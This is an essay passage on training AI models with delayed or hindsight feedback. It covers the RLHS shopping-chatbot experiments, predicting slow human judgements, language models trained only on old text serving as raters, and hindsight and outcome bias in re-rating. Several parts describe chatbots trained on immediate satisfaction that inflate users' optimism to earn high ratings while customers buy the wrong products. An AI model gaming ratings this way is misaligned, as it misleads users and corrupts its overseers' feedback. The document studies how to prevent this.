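The closest experiment, in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), took minutes instead of months. In it, 200 people shopped with a chatbot's help. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. Half used a chatbot trained on customers' immediate satisfaction, and they rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average after deciding whether to buy. The buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and the group's average fell to 2.65.

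Later evidence on a scientific question is rarely as clear as a product's specifications. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) used later papers to judge whether astronomers had answered research questions that software had written from older papers. Two people who labelled the same 90 items agreed little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.17). Leading AI models agreed with one another much more (0.60), but only weakly with a professional annotator (0.17 to 0.26), so checking AI judges only against each other would have made them look far too reliable. Mao blames the low agreement on the labels, which included "answered" and "partially addressed". Raters might agree more often about whether a claim is now accepted.

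Confirmations are also easier to recognise than failures. *Hakken* (2026), which checks a model's scientific predictions against the following decade of papers, points out that a prediction missing from those papers may be a discovery nobody has made yet. A developer who re-rates only the claims that seem settled will therefore get a sample with too many early claims that succeeded, and training on it could encourage bold guesses.

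### Showing raters a simulated future

Liang and colleagues developed their method to avoid waiting for the real outcome. They argue that anyone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice influences the prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making the user too optimistic. Under reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model acting as a "world model" generates the likely outcome, and the rater sees it before giving feedback. If the world model never sees the conversation, making the user too optimistic doesn't help the chatbot earn a higher rating.

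They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each case the chatbot, but not the customer, could see a table of three options with their prices and eight features. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, played both the customer and the world model. It also produced 11,000 comparisons by choosing between pairs of conversations. People took part only in the later evaluation.

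Liang and colleagues measured how well customers did by scoring a purchase that failed the requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0. The score for a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1. The table shows results for a small shopping assistant, Llama-2-7b, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
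|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the small assistant model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When a model was trained on customers' immediate feedback, customers were very satisfied, but most bought the wrong thing. Training on feedback given after they saw simulated outcomes left them less satisfied but better off, even when a weaker model simulated the outcomes.

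The study with real people had similar results. Those who used an RLHS-trained chatbot rated it 3.69 on average before learning how their purchase had turned out and 3.71 afterwards. Their average benefit was 0.43 and their regret rate was 23 per cent, compared with −0.16 and 64 per cent for the group whose chatbot was trained on immediate satisfaction. RLHS training on shopping alone also raised another small model's average accuracy on tests for made-up facts from 44 to 50 per cent, though its score on a measure of sycophancy hardly changed.

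The shopping test had a table of true answers, but in March 2020 a simulator could have based its futures only on what it had already learned. In the earlier example of a school, opening the windows causes one unit of discomfort and prevents ten units of harm if the virus is airborne. A simulator that had learned from WHO's statements might have given airborne spread a 5 per cent chance. In 95 of every 100 simulated winters, the rater would have seen cold pupils and no benefit. The average harm prevented would have been half a unit, less than the discomfort, so advice to open the windows would have scored badly. If the simulator had put the chance at 50 per cent, the average would have been five units and the same advice would have scored well.

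Liang and colleagues accept that a simulator may be wrong, but argue that the chatbot cannot exploit its errors because they do not depend on what the chatbot says. Although this removes a reason to manipulate the rater, a simulator that shares an error with the consensus would still penalise an early claim every time. A developer could override the simulator and show raters equal numbers of futures with and without airborne spread, which would at least make them consider the consequences of being wrong. But the developer would then be choosing the probability of airborne spread, which is the point in dispute.

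### Predicting a slower judgement

An older idea is to predict what a person would think after careful work. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides by the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes an agent that takes whichever action people would approve of most after "slow judgment", which could include running experiments and talking to experts. Because slow judgments take a lot of time, a developer would collect a few of them along with many quick ones, and train a model to predict the slow judgments from the quick ones.

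Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. Some questions asked for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others asked whether a politician's statement was true. For these, people could search the web. Each person gave a probability after 30 seconds and could revise it twice, with up to eight minutes in total.

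The results were disappointing. On political statements, the best method's average squared error in predicting people's final probabilities was 0.123, compared with 0.137 for always guessing 50 per cent. Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were a poor test, because slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones by less than they had hoped, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. There were also too few questions for the methods of the time to learn which were difficult.

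Predicting what people will conclude is very different from finding the truth. A predictor that was given every right answer, and predicted that everyone would end up certain of it, had an error of 0.242 on the political statements. This was much worse than guessing 50 per cent, because most people were still unsure after their research. A model rewarded for predicting people's conclusions can therefore be expected to reproduce their doubts and mistakes.

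Ought, the research organisation that worked with Evans on the project, says on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that the data-collection app has been discontinued. One distant successor, *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), tests whether AI models judge better after discussing a question, and in one part treats editors' verdicts on research papers as the right answers. A model that learned to match such verdicts might also learn reviewers' dislike of unwelcome results. No known study has trained a model to predict how opinion on a disputed fact will change as evidence arrives.

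Eight minutes, or even a week, would have been too short for the airborne claim, because a careful person in March 2020 would have spent part of that time reading WHO's reasons for rejecting it. To predict opinion 21 months ahead, a model would need examples of how earlier disputes developed. The 512 medical questions in *Facts Fade Fast* on which a later review changed the verdict would supply some. The developer would also have to include questions on which the verdict stayed the same, or the model would learn to predict that every consensus will soon be overturned.

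### Testing the methods on old disputes

A method that helps with claims ahead of consensus should also work on disputes that have already ended. But today's models have been trained on text that reveals how those disputes ended, and telling them to ignore it does not work. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that asking GPT-5 to answer as of a past date reduced the share of facts it claimed to know from 39 to 1 per cent but hardly changed its accuracy. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) instead trains a model to reason only from evidence available before a given date, and rewards good predictions only once the model has stopped making claims based on later information. Even then, later information that the model doesn't mention might influence which of the old evidence it uses.

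A cleaner solution is to train a model only on old text, as Owain Evans proposed in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. In one of his examples, a researcher would take a model whose training text ends in 2019, give it the evidence from the first year of the pandemic as it accumulated, and see whether it could predict what came next. This is close to the test needed for the airborne claim. Evans expected cost to be a serious obstacle, since a leading model might need 50 trillion words and more than $200 million to train. He suggested training one model in date order and saving a copy at each cutoff.

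Researchers have since built smaller models with much earlier cutoffs. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from before 1913. When they trained it to answer questions, they restricted the example answers to words from historical documents to keep out modern ideas. They also wrote a test of 2,344 events to measure the model's knowledge of events before its cutoff and check for information about later ones.

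Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. They measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were under the model. Improbability rose for events after the cutoff, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But some later information had leaked into the training data through misdated documents and modern footnotes, and the model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

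A researcher could use such a model as a rater from the past. In 1930 most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's claim, first made in 1912, that the continents move. Most physicists rejected Dayton Miller's claim to have detected the ether, a substance once thought to carry light. Both men cited evidence, but only Wegener was right. The researcher would ask the model to score answers defending each of these claims, and answers defending many similar pairs of claims. If it marked down the true claims as heavily as the false ones, it would be following the consensus. The researcher could then train copies of the model on approval, simulated hindsight or forecasts, and compare the probabilities they gave to the true and false claims.

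No such test is known, and current historical models may be too weak for it. Levine and colleagues report that all of talkie's correct answers in a programming test were one-line programs or small changes to examples. During training, they also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score how well talkie followed instructions, but in a test of early claims such as continental drift, a judge trained on later evidence would give away the answer. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their historical models as the judges.

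Tests with more recent cutoffs are easier to run but harder to interpret. *BioDisco* (2025) generated biomedical hypotheses with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge ends in September 2021, and compared them with hypotheses published later. It reports a median similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.34 between unrelated published hypotheses. But hypotheses on the same topic usually resemble each other more than hypotheses on different topics, so the higher score is only weak evidence of foresight.

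Mao's astronomy test is more relevant here because it counted how often later research overturned an assumption that a generated question had challenged. This happened for none of the 125 questions written by a language model alone, but for 13 per cent of those from a system that first looked for patterns in the published evidence. The language model had an unfair advantage, since its training data probably included some of the later papers. Later papers took up 96 per cent of its questions, so it was good at asking what astronomers would go on to study, but it was not good at identifying where they were wrong.

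### Judging a guess when you know the answer

People who know how something ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. Groups who had read that a different outcome happened also judged that outcome more likely.

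Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Outcome bias is the related habit of judging a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a surgeon decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. Students rated the surgeon's thinking as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the surgeon knew the same things in both cases.

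Raters in 2022 might make both mistakes about answers from March 2020. They might reward a chatbot that had guessed "airborne" without evidence and mark down one that had put the chance of airborne spread at 50 per cent, for missing what now seemed obvious.

The same experiments suggest that telling raters to ignore the outcome and score the reasoning on the evidence of the time is not enough. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and they still gave it too high a probability. Baron and Hershey's students generally agreed that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but the outcomes still did.

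Hiding the outcome from raters works better than asking them to disregard it. A developer could choose disputes that few people remember, remove the names, and supply only documents from before the answer's date. In Mahoney's study, reviewers judged a paper's methods more evenly when they had not seen its results, which suggests that this would help. It would not work for the dispute over airborne spread, because almost every rater would recognise it, but a historical model could replace the rater in that case.

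Even biased re-rating may be better than rating on the day. Suppose the evidence in March 2020 supported a 50 per cent chance, but hindsight makes a later rater think it supported 73 per cent, the same 23-point shift as in Fischhoff's example. Each rater penalises an answer by the squared difference between the probability it gives and their own.

| Chance of airborne spread that the answer gives | Rater in March 2020, believing 5% | Later rater with hindsight bias, believing 73% | Rater who reads the old evidence correctly, believing 50% |
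|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.462 | 0.203 |
| 50% | 0.203 | 0.053 | 0.000 |
| 99% | 0.884 | 0.068 | 0.240 |

The later rater puts the honest answer first, though it only narrowly beats the overconfident one.

Hindsight bias also does less damage if the developer re-rates the claims that failed as well as those that succeeded. In a hypothetical set of claims that each had an even chance on the evidence, raters remember the true half as 73 per cent likely and the false half as 27 per cent likely. Nothing distinguishes the two halves when the model answers, so its average penalty is 0.053 if it says 50 per cent and 0.106 if it says 73 per cent. The honest answer, 50 per cent, therefore still gets the lower penalty. If the developer re-rates only the claims that came true, 73 per cent becomes the best answer, and the model learns to overstate how likely its claims are.

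This calculation works only if raters score probabilities. If they compare "airborne" with "not airborne", they will pick whichever turned out to be right, and no single comparison can show whether that answer came from good judgement or luck.

### Old answers, retired models and another wrong consensus

By the time raters can judge an answer properly, the developer will often have retired the model that wrote it. Comparisons of the old model's answers can still help to fit a reward model or train a new model through direct preference optimisation, but they correct the old model's habits. A new model that no longer flatly repeats official statements will learn little from comparisons that penalise that habit.

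The developer must also keep copies of the pages the model read, as they stood at the time, along with the answers, so that raters can judge whether each answer fitted the evidence of its day. A link to WHO's page on COVID-19 would not be enough, because WHO later rewrote it. Keeping users' questions for years also raises privacy problems, because people ask chatbots about their health and their families.

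Nobody can know in advance which answers will be worth revisiting. If the consensus reverses on one stored claim in a hundred, re-rating 10,000 claims will cover about 100 reversals, and most of the money will be spent on answers that raters judge much as before. Re-rating only the reversals would be far cheaper, but the new ratings would then train the model only on disputes that the dissenters won.

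The second judgment may also come too soon. Raters who looked again at the airborne claim in June 2020 would have found that WHO still rejected it. It took until the 1960s, after surveys of the sea floor, for most geologists to accept Wegener's claim that the continents move, so raters who followed the consensus would still have marked him down forty years after he made it.
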